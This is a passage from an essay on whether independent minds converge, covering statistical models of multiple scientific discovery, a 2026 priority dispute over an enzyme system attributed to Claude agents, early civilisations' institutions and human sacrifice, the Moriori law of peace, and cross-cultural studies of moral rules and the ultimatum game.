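where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Price set μ at 1, assumed 1,000 possible discoveries and compared the result with Merton's counts.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson prediction |
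|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | at least 8 | 0.6 |

The match is close for the smaller groups, though Price chose the figure of 1,000 to suit the data. The psychologist Dean Simonton later fitted the same kind of model to 579 multiples and found an average somewhat below one. He took this to mean that discovery involves many attempts, each with a low chance of success. Pairs are by far the most common groups in the lists. If ten prepared scientists each had a 90% chance of success, nine or all ten would succeed about three-quarters of the time, and large groups would be common.

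The model fits less well at the other end of the table. Under a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets should equal μ/3, the ratio of quadruplets to triplets μ/4, and so on. In Merton's figures, the first three ratios give a μ of 0.85, 1.33 and 1.76. The last estimate rests on few cases, and historians may be more likely to notice discoveries made by many people. But the estimates would also rise if some discoveries attracted many more capable searchers than others, which seems likely anyway.

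### How much was inevitable?

Multiples can be common even when discoveries are far from inevitable. With an average of one success, 63% of possible discoveries get made, and more than four in ten of those get made more than once. Yet 37% never get made at all. The picture depends heavily on the average:

| Average successes | Never made | Made once | Made more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
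| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Suppose two isolated civilisations work on the same questions. If each would make a particular discovery once on average, each has a 0.63 chance of making it at least once, and the chance that both do is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%. If the average is three, the chance that both do is about 90%. The average rises as people keep trying, so the two civilisations could know quite different things in any given century and still end up with much the same science. A developer that sets a thousand AI agents to work on one problem also raises the average.

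We cannot tell from the model which discoveries are unlikely. If half of them have an average of 0.2 and half an average of 1.8, the overall average is still one, and the share of multiples hardly changes, at 28%. But searchers make 83% of the discoveries in the easier half and only 18% in the harder half. Nobody can check the figure for discoveries never made, because there is no list of them. Merton acknowledged a related gap in the record, which shows who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed. He concluded that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified.

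The model may also underestimate how inevitable discoveries are. It treats scientists' attempts as independent, but scientists read journals and tend to drop a problem once someone has solved it. If ten people would each have found an answer within a decade, but news of the first solution spreads within a year, only one or two will be recorded as discoverers. We should expect such small groups whether the others would have failed or just stopped trying. It is therefore hard to distinguish Merton's theory from Simonton's using only lists of discoveries.

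### Objections to the lists

Many entries on such lists may group together different discoveries, because general descriptions make agreement look greater than it was. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas confused a class of inventions with its members, so that several quite different machines could count as one invention. The historian Thomas Kuhn raised a similar difficulty in 1959 about the conservation of energy, a standard example. He examined twelve people who grasped at least part of the idea between about 1830 and 1850, and found that few of them said the same thing. Later physicists, who had the complete theory, could see what the fragments had in common. Even Darwin and Wallace differed, since Darwin built his case on how farmers breed animals, while Wallace's essay argued that domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones.

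Another objection is that the lists mix simultaneous discoveries with rediscoveries. *Mathematical Treasures* credited Seki with the theorem on volumes named after Pappus and Guldin, who lived some 1,300 years apart. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* reports that historians have judged Pappus's and Guldin's discoveries independent, though a Latin edition of Pappus had been on sale for decades before Guldin published. A long gap gives knowledge of the first discovery time to reach the later discoverer. It also counts against the idea that the discovery was "in the air", since the same ideas must have been available to everyone at the time, yet only one person made the discovery. But a true rediscovery in a very different age is better evidence of an attractor than two discoveries in the same decade, because the discoverers have less in common.

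The most serious objection to using these discoveries as evidence here is that the discoverers had similar training. Merton himself argued that scientists far apart make the same discovery because they respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. He called the scientist who works entirely alone a fiction, like Robinson Crusoe. These shared forces are a common cause of the discoveries, which makes the discoveries weaker evidence of what isolated minds would do. Merton also mentions that scientists working separately have sometimes made the same error, which is a sign of dependence among them, as it is among chat models.

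### Could successful science have been different?

Philosophers of science have asked whether a different history could have produced a science as successful as ours but with different content. Ian Hacking gave the debate its modern form in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). *Inevitabilists* hold that any successful investigation of the same subject would arrive at much the same results, while *contingentists* hold that it might not. Hacking's main example came from Andrew Pickering, who argued that physicists in the 1970s could have developed a successful physics without quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. This claim is stronger than saying that physicists might have failed or used other names for the same particles.

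Inevitabilists can reply that nobody has produced such a physics. The French philosopher Léna Soler argues that contingentists need not accept this demand to "put up or shut up". Nobody has paid thousands of physicists to spend decades building a rival physics, so the lack of one is poor evidence that it could not exist.

The closest thing to a real rival is a version of quantum mechanics that Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 and David Bohm developed in 1952. In it, a particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion, whereas in the standard version a particle generally has no definite position until someone measures it. The two versions make the same predictions for ordinary experiments. The philosopher James Cushing argued in 1994 that physicists might well have adopted Bohm's version if events in the 1920s had gone slightly differently. An inevitabilist can answer that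 the predictions are the result and the rest is interpretation, but a contingentist can object that the two versions disagree about what the world is made of, which is an important difference. Much of the dispute is about what counts as the same result, and a similar problem arises when people ask whether two AI systems have the same values.

In an essay on weapons research, Hacking also argued that military funding affects which questions scientists are able to ask, even if it does not decide which answers are true. This distinction between questions and answers fits the record of isolated mathematicians. Multiple discoveries in modern science add little evidence about it, because nearly all the discoverers belonged to one scientific community and had inherited its questions.

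### The enzyme dispute of 2026

A recent case shows how hard it is to establish independence when one of the discoverers is an AI system. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery by agents running Claude, its AI model, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, was first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of a type that writes DNA from RNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of these 20 systems, found in viruses that infect bacteria, had a known enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Its function is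 unknown.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that his team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre said this information might have helped train later models. He does not allege deliberate copying, and Recul reports that he thinks it more plausible that existing knowledge and human direction played a larger part than Anthropic suggested.

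Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the first point does not address his complaint. If the other two are correct, they rule out the most direct ways his drafts could have reached the agents.

Claude and Mestre's team could still have reached the same finding through the ordinary routes by which scientists come to share ideas. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Claude may have learned from papers that Mestre's team had also read. The bioengineer Seth Shipman told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", so hints of the pattern may have been circulating. The scientists who wrote the prompt could have steered the search without knowing anything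 about Mestre. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's post limits their part to the prompt and the laboratory work, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The repeats may also simply be conspicuous to anyone who looks at the right stretch of DNA, in which case two searches would find them independently.

Historians could settle the dispute over calculus because they could read Leibniz's dated papers. The corresponding evidence here would be Mestre's drafts, Claude's training data and the full record of the agents' search. Mestre has not published his findings, and outsiders cannot search the training data for traces of them.

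## Social norms that developed in isolation

Because the Americas were long separated from the Old World, we can compare the norms that developed in each, just as we can compare their mathematics, where the Maya zero is a good test case. The first Americans arrived in small bands of hunters and gatherers. They may have brought rituals and marriage rules, so customs shared by such bands on both sides could come from common ancestors. But nobody had kings, tax collectors or temple priests yet, so any similarities in these roles developed later.

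In *Understanding Early Civilizations*, the archaeologist Bruce Trigger compared seven early civilisations that he treated as independent in origin. Four were in the Old World (Egypt, Mesopotamia, Shang China and the Yoruba of West Africa) and three in the Americas (the Classic Maya, the Inca, and the Aztecs with their neighbours). Because of Galton's problem, fewer than seven count as independent cases, since Egypt had early contact with Mesopotamia and the Aztecs inherited much from older Mesoamerican peoples. The safest count is one case on each side of the Atlantic.

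### Kings, tribute and slaves

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century already had words for most of the institutions they found there. In Mexico they fought the Mexica, the people who led the Aztec empire from Tenochtitlan, now Mexico City.

| Institution | Americas | Old World | Where practice differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kings with divine ancestry | Inca emperors claimed descent from the Sun | Egyptian kings claimed to be sons of the sun god Re | Mexica nobles chose each ruler from one family; Tlaxcala had a ruling council and Athens an assembly |
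| Forced labour for the state | Inca subjects owed turns of work, called *mit'a* | Egyptian villagers owed work on royal projects | The Inca state ran without money; Old World empires mostly used silver or coins |
| Tribute from conquered towns | Cloaks, cacao and feathers for the Mexica | Horses, timber and silver for the Assyrians | The Mexica left most local rulers in place; the Assyrians often installed governors |
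| Slavery | Debtors and captives in Mexico; hereditary slaves on the north-west coast of North America | Captives and their descendants in Rome | A Mexica slave's children were usually free; a Roman slave's children were slaves |

The terms of these institutions varied about as much within each landmass as between landmasses. Slavery existed even in societies without a state. Among the Haida and Tlingit of the north-west coast of North America, who lived largely by fishing, nobles owned slaves and the slaves' children.

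Nations with similar institutions also admired different ways of life. According to the McGill Reporter's *Trigger*, the Aztecs considered death in battle the highest glory, while the Shang valued military skill more as a way to capture animals and people for sacrifice. The Yoruba admired successful politicians, many of whom had started as traders.

Marriage between royal siblings is a more surprising parallel. Nearly every recorded culture forbids ordinary siblings to marry, but Dobbs (2010) lists Egypt, Inca Peru and Hawaii among the societies that exempted royalty. Hawaiian chiefs treated such marriages as a privilege of their rank. By most accounts, the last Inca emperors before the Spanish conquest married full sisters, as did many of the Ptolemies, the Greek dynasty that ruled Egypt until 30 BC. Few marriages between full siblings are confirmed among earlier Egyptian kings. Polynesians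 and South Americans met around AD 1200, as the sweet potato's spread to Polynesia and traces in their DNA show, but the Inca custom seems to date from the fifteenth century, too late for that meeting to explain it.

The most likely explanation for sibling marriage in royal families is that a family claiming descent from gods has no equals to marry outside itself. A sister has the right rank and brings no ambitious in-laws. Any such dynasty could have reasoned this way, but many never acted on it. This explanation also doesn't account for the marriages between brothers and sisters that census returns from Roman Egypt record among ordinary people. Scheidel (2003) finds no compelling explanation for these marriages in earlier work and notes a dispute over whether the couples were biological siblings.

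Peoples who had never met each developed slavery, forced labour and rule by divine descent, which most people now condemn. Convergence on a norm therefore does not show that the norm is right. If independent agreement were the only test, slavery would have a better claim to be right than its abolition, which spread in modern times largely from a few connected countries around the Atlantic.

Isolated societies were probably drawn toward similar norms, but these were whatever norms suited the people in charge. Farmers could not take their fields with them, so an armed minority could live off their harvests. Anyone who checks a wrong sum can find the mistake, but the slaves, whom slavery hurt most, had no part in setting the norm that allowed it. Slaves ran away in both Mexico and Rome, which suggests that the norm was weak evidence of what they themselves valued.

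### Human sacrifice

The Mexica killed people in public as offerings to their gods and displayed the skulls on a large wooden rack near their main temple. World Archaeology's *‘Tower of skulls’ discovered in Tenochtitlan* (2021) dates the excavated rack to the reign of Ahuizotl, at the end of the fifteenth century. Archaeologists estimate that it held several thousand skulls at a time, according to The Independent's *Discovery of hundreds of human sacrifice skulls*. The skulls confirm the practice independently of the written accounts, which are suspect. Some colonial accounts give 80,400 victims for a single ceremony in 1487, a figure that few historians accept. Chávez Balderas (2024), in *The Offering of Life*, points out that Spaniards used the chroniclers' stories to justify the conquest, and argues that sacrifice was not the centre of Mexica religious life.

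Old World rulers had done similar things. Egypt's first kings had servants buried around their tombs, and attendants died with the rulers of Ur in Mesopotamia. Shang kings in China sacrificed thousands of captives to their ancestors. The Romans considered human sacrifice barbaric, but three times, in moments of panic, they buried pairs of Gauls and Greeks alive in the city, the last in about 113 BC.

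These killings had different purposes. A servant buried with a king was supposed to go on serving him, while a Mexica captive was supposed to feed a god. Calling both "human sacrifice" therefore makes these peoples seem to agree more than they did, as general labels do in lists of multiple discoveries. They did share the belief that a ritual could make it right to kill someone who had done nothing wrong.

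The clearest difference is that many Old World societies gave up human sacrifice before 1492. Egyptian kings dropped it within two or three centuries of unification. The Roman senate banned it in 97 BC, and the Chinese state of Qin banned burying attendants with its rulers in 384 BC. Such changes could be reversed, however. The early Ming emperors revived the custom in China, with their concubines as the victims, and it ended only in 1464.

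The suggestion that the Americas were at an earlier stage does not explain the difference well, in terms of either population or time. Overcoming Bias' *The Puzzle of Human Sacrifice* quotes an argument that sacrifice began to decline once a society had more than about 100,000 people, but the Aztec empire had at least five million by the lowest estimate in Safranski's *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society*. Builders at Teotihuacan, near the later Tenochtitlan, buried well over a hundred victims under one pyramid around AD 200, so sacrifice lasted at least thirteen centuries in central Mexico, far longer than in Egypt.

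Some Old World societies gave up human sacrifice under outside influence. Rome suppressed it in the lands it conquered, and Christianity and Islam spread the prohibition much further. Rome and Qin are better evidence that large states tend to abandon the practice, because they had no meaningful contact when they passed their laws against it. We can't know whether the American societies that still practiced it would have stopped independently, because the Spanish ended it by force. Colonial texts describe a priest-king, Quetzalcoatl of Tula, who refused to sacrifice people, but missionaries had good reason to favor that story.

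### What Nahua elders taught

The Mexica and their neighbours spoke Nahuatl, and historians call its speakers Nahua. At births, weddings and the installation of rulers, Nahua elders gave formal speeches known as *huehuetlatolli*, "the words of the elders". The Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún collected many of them in the sixth book of the Florentine Codex, an encyclopedia of Nahua life that he completed in the 1570s.

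Much of their advice would have seemed familiar in Athens or Confucius's China. Speakers recommend hard work, modest speech and restraint in drink and sex. In *Weaving the Good Life*, Maffie (2018) quotes a noblewoman who tells her daughter that people live along a mountain ridge with an abyss on each side, and fall if they leave the middle. Aristotle also placed each virtue between two faults, such as courage, between cowardice and rashness.

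The Mexican historian Miguel León-Portilla argued in the 1950s that the Nahua sages were philosophers in the full sense. He highlighted their phrase "face and heart", which stood for a person's character and what education was supposed to form. Purcell (2018), in *Life on the slippery Earth*, compares the speeches for a new king to those in Plato's *Symposium*, where each guest tries to give the most moving praise of love. Purcell also finds that the Nahua, unlike the Greeks, aimed at a rooted, worthwhile life more than a happy one, and expected people to need others to keep them from slipping.

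A larger difference is that Aristotle's ethics has nothing like the Mexica idea of debt to the gods. According to Maffie's *The Nature of Mexica Ethics*, scholars widely agree that the Mexica saw human beings as born in debt to the beings who created them. The Mexica repaid the gods with incense, quails, drops of their own blood, and human lives. A Nahuatl term for such offerings means the payment of a debt.

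So the same Aztec ethics that taught moderation also helped to justify human sacrifice. Greeks and Romans agreed that people should repay what they owe, and many of them sacrificed animals to their gods for that reason. The disagreement about killing people was therefore partly about whether gods had given people life and needed feeding in return. Someone who stopped believing this would lose a reason for sacrifice without changing any terminal value. But the belief did not settle who should be sacrificed. Aztec nobles offered some of their own blood, while captives and purchased slaves were killed.

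It is hard to say how much of the resemblance to Old World ethics comes from the people who wrote the speeches down. *The Renaissance Reception of Nahua Paideia* describes how Sahagún wanted to separate "the good from the bad" in Nahua culture in order to convert its people. That gave him a motive to preserve whatever a Christian could admire. Magaloni Kerpel explains in *Powerful Words and Eloquent Images* that Nahua scholars and artists wrote and painted the codex with him at a college in Tlatelolco. They knew their own traditions, but the friars had also taught them Latin and Christian doctrine. A European education, with its categories of rhetoric and moral philosophy, is the kind of common cause that could make the ethics they recorded resemble Greek ethics.

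The speeches still deserve some weight as evidence. The same book contains long prayers to Tezcatlipoca and other gods, which a missionary is unlikely to have invented, and Sahagún defended it against rivals who called it fiction. The debt to the creators also remained in the text after his editing. But the speeches record what nobles said on formal occasions, and Mexica rulers had already tampered with the historical record. Pennock, in *Insights from the Ancient Word*, mentions a burning of books in 1431 that helped the elite impose an official history. The resemblance in everyday advice about character is probably real, but it would be much stronger evidence of convergence if someone had written the speeches down before 1519.

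### Sacrifice and rank in 93 cultures

If people settled their debts to the gods by killing captives and slaves, sacrifice may have been useful to those who ordered it. Joseph Watts reports in *Early human societies practice violent human sacrifice* that a person in Hawaii who broke a major taboo could offer a slave's life in place of their own, if they could afford a slave. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), Watts and four colleagues tested the idea that sacrifice was useful to those who ordered it, using records of 93 Austronesian cultures. The ancestors of these cultures spread from Taiwan over some five thousand years, west to Madagascar and east to Easter Island. The records describe each culture, as far as possible, before colonisation and conversion to a world religion.

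Forty of the 93 cultures practised human sacrifice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did human sacrifice create social stratification?* explains how the team defined three levels of stratification, and *The Dark Side of Religion* (2016), from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, gives the rate of sacrifice at each level.

| Stratification | Definition | Cultures with sacrifice |
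|---|---|---|
| Low | No inherited wealth or status | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Moderate | Inherited differences, but people could rise or fall within a lifetime | 17 of 46 (37%) |
| High | Inherited differences that seldom changed within a generation | 18 of 27 (67%) |

These percentages don't account for Galton's problem, so the team used family trees built from languages. Peoples who separated recently still share many basic words, such as those for "hand" and "eye", so shared words show roughly who descends from whom. Suppose six neighbouring islands all have sacrifice and a ruling class. The table above would count six matches. If the tree shows that one ancestral people already had both, the method counts one origin and six lines of descent in which the combination lasted.

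In the calculation, a culture can be in one of four states: neither trait, stratification alone, sacrifice alone, or both. Only one trait can change at a time, so there are eight possible changes between states. In the *independent* model, a culture gains or loses each trait at the same rate whether or not it has the other, so there are four rates to estimate. In the *dependent* model, all eight rates can differ. The researchers tested which model better explained the traits of the known cultures, and repeated the analysis over 4,200 likely trees because nobody knows the true one.

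The model in which human sacrifice and social stratification influenced each other's evolution fit the data better than the one in which they evolved independently. Gray and Watts (2017), in *Cultural macroevolution matters*, report that cultures with sacrifice were less likely to lose stratification than cultures without it, and more likely to shift to rigid inherited classes. Gray and Watts add that the practice need not have benefited the whole group, and that the result does not apply to modern societies, whose elites have subtler methods of maintaining control.

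Critics doubted the causal claim. The historian Jan Bremmer told The Christian Science Monitor that stratified communities were usually larger, and that a small community would not waste scarce people. Size could therefore explain much of the pattern, he argued. Bremmer also objected to recording sacrifice as a yes or no, because a culture that killed one person when a chief died counts the same as one that killed often.

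The cultural evolution researcher Peter Turchin, whom Safranski quotes, complained that the team had not tested its theory against a rival one. Turchin argues that war made societies large and hierarchical, their leaders abused their power, and sacrifice was a harmful by-product that made states less stable. Under the team's theory, sacrifice should persist in large states because it stabilises them, while under Turchin's it should disappear. The Austronesian sample can't settle this, because even Hawaii, its most complex society, had chiefdoms of at most about 100,000 people. The Egyptian and Roman cases support Turchin's theory, but the Mexica case does not.

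Other critics distrust the language trees because cultures borrow from their neighbours, which species mostly do not. Gray and Watts answer that simulated language trees keep their shape under realistic amounts of borrowing, and that the Austronesian tree fits the archaeology and genetics of the settlement. This supports the tree more than the conclusion drawn from it. If a chief copied both sacrifice and hereditary rank from a powerful neighbour, the double borrowing could look like evidence that one trait supports the other. Macdonald, Blanco-Portillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, found that kinds of cultural trait in the region differ in how much they are passed down by descent, so a language tree may suit some better than others.

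Stratification made sacrifice more likely but not inevitable. In the team's figures, nine of the 27 most stratified cultures did not practise it, and five of the 20 most equal ones did.

### The Moriori law of peace

The Moriori, a branch of the Austronesian family, banned killing altogether. They live on the Chatham Islands, nearly 800 kilometres from mainland New Zealand, and share their Polynesian ancestry with the Māori. Sources disagree about when they arrived. The historical account in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* gives a date between 1000 and 1400, while radiocarbon dates in the Ministry for Culture and Heritage's *Interim radiocarbon dating results shed new light on waka discovery* put the arrival of one canoe between 1440 and 1470. An archaeologist cited by Boast (2010), in *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court*, thinks a colder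 climate and rougher seas cut the islands off after about 1400. The next known visitors were British sailors in 1791.

According to Moriori tradition, the early settlers fought each other until the chief Nunuku-whenua forbade killing and cannibalism forever and cursed anyone who disobeyed. Quarrels continued, but RNZ's *Moriori* describes how men fought with long, thin staffs and stopped when one drew blood. Fathers took their sons to an altar, handed them the old weapons, explained what they were for and had the boys put them back. The Māori, by contrast, accepted war as a way to gain land.

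The story comes largely from Moriori elders who told it in the 1860s and later, while seeking freedom and the return of their land, so they had a motive to stress their peacefulness. Its dates are also doubtful. Davis and Solomon, in the encyclopedia Te Ara, write of 600 years of peace, but they also say settlement began around 1500, which would make that impossible. But people with the opposite motive confirm the main point. A member of one of the tribes that later invaded recalled hearing that the islanders had no weapons and did not know how to fight. Boast, who gave evidence for the other invading tribe at an official inquiry, calls the Moriori commitment to settling disputes peacefully unique in Polynesia.

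Conditions on the Chatham Islands probably helped the Moriori keep the peace. Sweet potatoes would not grow there, so there was little surplus for a ruling class to take, and the Moriori chose chiefs for skills such as fishing. A population of about 2,000 with nowhere to flee could not sustain long wars. Yet Mangaia, a Polynesian island with perhaps 3,000 people, had frequent wars and human sacrifice. Small, isolated societies could therefore become either peaceful or violent, and a single decision by people tired of fighting may have determined the outcome on the Chathams.

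In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, under pressure from enemies with muskets, arrived on a European ship. The Moriori fed them and nursed the sick. When the newcomers began to seize land, about a thousand Moriori met to decide what to do. The younger men pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one and argued that Nunuku's law could not have been meant for such a case. The elders replied that the law was a covenant with the gods and had no exceptions, and after three days they prevailed. The invaders attacked before the Moriori could offer to share the islands. They killed around 300 people, about a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori remained.

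The elders kept to the ban even when keeping it did their people far more harm than breaking it would have, which shows that it had become more than a way to avoid destructive wars. Within a few centuries, two peoples with the same ancestors had developed incompatible norms about killing.

A court had to choose between those norms in 1870. Under Moriori law, anyone who killed a person lost all right to land. A chief of one of the invading tribes testified that his people had taken the islands, and killed those who ran away, "in accordance with our custom". The judge gave particular weight to conquest before 1840 and awarded the Māori more than 97% of the land. The Māori norm had replaced the Moriori one after contact because the Māori had muskets and were willing to use them. Many other norms must have disappeared in the same way before anyone wrote them down, so the surviving record probably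 makes isolated societies look more alike, and more warlike, than they were.

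## Moral rules and fairness measured across many societies

Striking cases like the Moriori law of peace can't show how common moral agreement is, because historians notice them for being unusual. Some researchers have instead searched the records of many societies for the same few rules, and found a great deal of agreement. Others have had people in many places play the same games or respond to the same stories, and the results have varied widely.

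### Seven rules in 60 societies

The best-known evidence of agreement comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019). Its theory is that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which are situations where everyone can gain by working together, or at least by avoiding a harmful fight. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, distinguishes several of these problems. From them, the paper predicts that every society will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good.

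They tested this on an archive of ethnographies, which are descriptions of societies by people who have lived in them. They used 60 societies from six regions, a sample that archivists had designed to reduce Galton's problem. Two of the authors read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and noted whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the prediction, went through the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion. This left 962 judgments, and the behaviour counted as good in 961 of them.

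| Behaviour | Passages that approve | Societies (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed goods | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 54 |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed the thief feared no one. Seven other passages about the Chuuk favoured respect for property, so they did not count as a society that rejected the rule. Curry and colleagues think admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property here. They may be right, but their theory can easily accommodate such exceptions, since it allows people to condemn a cooperative behaviour whenever it interferes with a more important one. In a comment printed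 with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom was unsure what finding would refute the theory.

Some of the agreement comes from the method. The readers counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Words like "bravery" and "theft" also imply a moral judgment, so an ethnographer whose hosts were proud of a cattle raid might well not call it theft.

The total of 961 also exaggerates the evidence, because many passages describe the same societies. For dividing disputed goods there are only nine societies. Suppose that one society in ten disapproved of it. Nine societies picked at random would still all approve 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so the study can't rule this out. For property, with 54 societies, the chance would be only 0.3%. (The readers did find plenty of praise for sharing, but they often couldn't tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends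 or rivals, so they left it out.)

These societies also were not isolated from one another in the way the Americas were from the Old World before 1492. The sample includes Serbs, Koreans and Highland Scots, and half of the sources date from 1967 or later, by which time traders, missionaries and officials had reached nearly everyone. But contact is a poor explanation for some of the rules, such as looking after one's children, which people hardly need to learn from outsiders. More plausibly, people everywhere settle on similar rules because they have relatives, rivals and belongings, and so face the same problems. The rules would then be attractors only for beings with those problems, and a creature without relatives, for example, would have no use for a rule about helping family.

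### What the list leaves out

The readers looked only for the seven behaviours that the theory predicts, so the study can't show whether societies agree about anything else. Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also care about sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory leaves out disgust, which other psychologists connect with a moral concern for purity. Curry and colleagues replied that many sexual rules may be about cooperation, since infidelity breaks an agreement and incest harms close kin. They admitted that they had not yet tested this.

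Researchers still disagree about what belongs on such a list. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theories of this kind cover all moral concerns outside the West, and starts instead from traditional lists of acts believed to bring divine punishment. *Separate and unequal* (2026) describes a rival scheme with six domains, including purity.

Gaps in the records also make the evidence harder to interpret. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven rules in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, and inferred that fuller records would reveal more agreement. They may be right, but *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that information goes missing from such databases in systematic ways, so what ethnographers left out may differ from what they recorded.

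In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words for each of the seven rules, such as "clan" for family, "gallant" for heroism and "ownership" for property, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The frequencies differed only slightly between regions, and between farmers, herders and hunters. The researchers concluded that most of the rules are present in most societies.

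This is weaker evidence than the number of societies suggests. Word counts can't distinguish praise from blame, as the authors acknowledge, so a passage against helping one's family would score the same as a passage in favour. The dictionaries matched the human readers' decisions about 80% of the time, but most paragraphs contain none of the rules. The readers found approval of helping family in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 94% of the time. The family dictionary flagged 110 of those 138 paragraphs but also 469 others, so four in five of its hits were wrong. The method found the fairness rule in 58% of the original societies, while the human readers found it in 15%.

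Alfano and colleagues also read some of the passages and found counterexamples, which are more informative. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. Pashtun children in northern Pakistan learned to steal from other houses, and adults took success as a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung of southern Africa admired healers and, according to their ethnographer, attached no value to fighting. Alfano and colleagues regard such cases as competition between the seven rules. That fits the Bedouin raid, where courage counted for more than an enemy's property, but it fits the !Kung less well, because the passage describes a people who didn't prize bravery in battle, not one who valued something else more.

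### Approval without weights or limits

Curry's study recorded whether people approved of a behaviour, but its authors say they could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they settled conflicts between values. It therefore supports a more modest claim than his statement, quoted in Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, that "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The authors' impression from their reading was that priorities varied. Some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse. The duty of revenge was overwhelming in one place but gave way to group harmony in another.

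The rules may also apply only to some people. The instructions to the readers defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", and they counted going to war for one's group as helping it. Two peoples who raided each other could therefore both score as loyal, brave and respectful of property. Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies varied in who could own what, including whether people could own each other, so a slaveholding society could score as respecting property because it protected owners.

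*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found limits of this kind in people's judgments. Participants in all seven societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. So the tendency to limit a rule may itself be widespread, but it leads people in different places to protect different victims.

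### Dividing 100 units

Games played for real money give a better idea of how people weigh values against each other, because players have to give up one thing for another. In the *ultimatum game*, an experimenter gives two strangers a sum to divide, say 100 units. The proposer offers the responder a share, say 30. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 70 and the responder gets 30. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. They play once and never learn each other's identity. A responder who cared only about money would accept even 1 unit, and a proposer who expected this and also cared only about money would offer 1 and keep 99.

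Hardly anyone plays like this. University students in many countries most often offer 50, and they refuse offers of 20 about half the time. But a generous offer may be selfish if the proposer fears a refusal. Suppose that responders always accept 40 but accept 10 only two times in three. Offering 40 leaves the proposer with 60 for certain, and offering 10 leaves an average of 90 × 2/3 = 60. Researchers therefore have to look at refusals as well as offers.

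Students in different countries live rather similar lives, so for *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Most stakes were worth at least a day's wages. The differences were much larger than among students, as a selection of the results shows.

| Society | Average offer | Refusals |
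|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of the 15 societies, but behaviour otherwise varied in surprising ways. More than three-quarters of the offers among the Machiguenga were below 30%, yet responders refused only one. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half almost as readily as offers below half. In their villages, a large gift puts the recipient in debt to the giver, who may later demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support. Refusing a large offer may therefore be prudent, or at least habitual, even if it looks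 irrational to an economist.

### Markets and cooperation

Henrich and colleagues found that two features of a society went with higher offers. One was how much people gained by working with others outside their close family. The other was market integration, which combined trade, settlement size and political complexity. The researchers ranked the societies on both, and the formula that fitted the results best was

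average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation + 1.2 × market integration

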